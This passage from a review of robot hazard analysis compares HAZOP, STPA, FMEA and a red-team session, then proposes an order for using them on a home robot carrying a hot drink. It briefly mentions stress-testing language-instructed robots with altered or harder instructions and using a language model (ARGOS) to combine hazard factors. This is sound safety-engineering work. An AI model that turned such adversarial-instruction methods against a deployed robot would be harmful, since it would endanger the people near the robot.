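Most existing direct comparisons are between similar methods. Guiochet compared HAZOP-UML with a workshop, Huck and colleagues compared guided searches with random ones, and Chen and colleagues compared ARGOS with other prompts to the same language model. Karnik and colleagues found that rephrasing the original instructions lowered the success rate on CALVIN to 66.9%, and that their method produced harder instructions than rephrasing did. The mammography researchers, however, used two established hazard analyses on the same robot.

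None of these studies includes an HRRT session, so they can't show whether such a session finds more hazards than HAZOP or STPA for the same effort. They also don't compare an automated search with an established hazard analysis on the same robot. Their percentages can't be used to compare the methods, because a failed instruction, an unsafe sequence and an entry in a hazard list are different things.

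### A suggested order

No study has tested the order in which a team should use these methods. The order below is based on what each method needs before it can start and on the lower cost of making design changes early.

1. Define the robot's limits and list foreseeable misuse, as ISO 12100 requires. Walk through the building and have people write down hazards before they look at any marked by software, so that they don't simply agree with its list.
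2. Use STPA on a sketch of the control system. If it shows that braking can spill the water, the team can still choose a lidded mug or connect the gripper's sensors to the wheel controller.
3. Hold the HRRT session. The red team should try to add people, objects and events that the sketch left out, such as the dog in the doorway.
4. Apply HAZOP guide words to every precondition in the revised model. Doing this after the session means that the new conditions get the same scrutiny as the old ones. ARGOS can then combine the listed factors in threes, which a check of pairs would miss.
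5. Carry out an FMEA once the engineers have chosen the parts.
6. Run simulated people and altered scenes against the software that will control the robot. If it takes spoken or written orders, vary the instructions too. Test the most serious accidents on the real robot with a dummy and cold water.

A small team that can't do all of this should at least hold the session and apply the guide words to the robot's most dangerous action, since neither requires a simulator or a finished robot. If the robot moves directly from images and instructions, without a planner, it has no preconditions to correct, so the team should prioritize the simulated tests.

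The team should add later results to the model. If a simulation shows the child reaching for the mug from behind the robot, the team needs to write a predicate for that and apply the guide words to it. It doesn't have to repeat the analysis of the gripper pads unless the change affects them.
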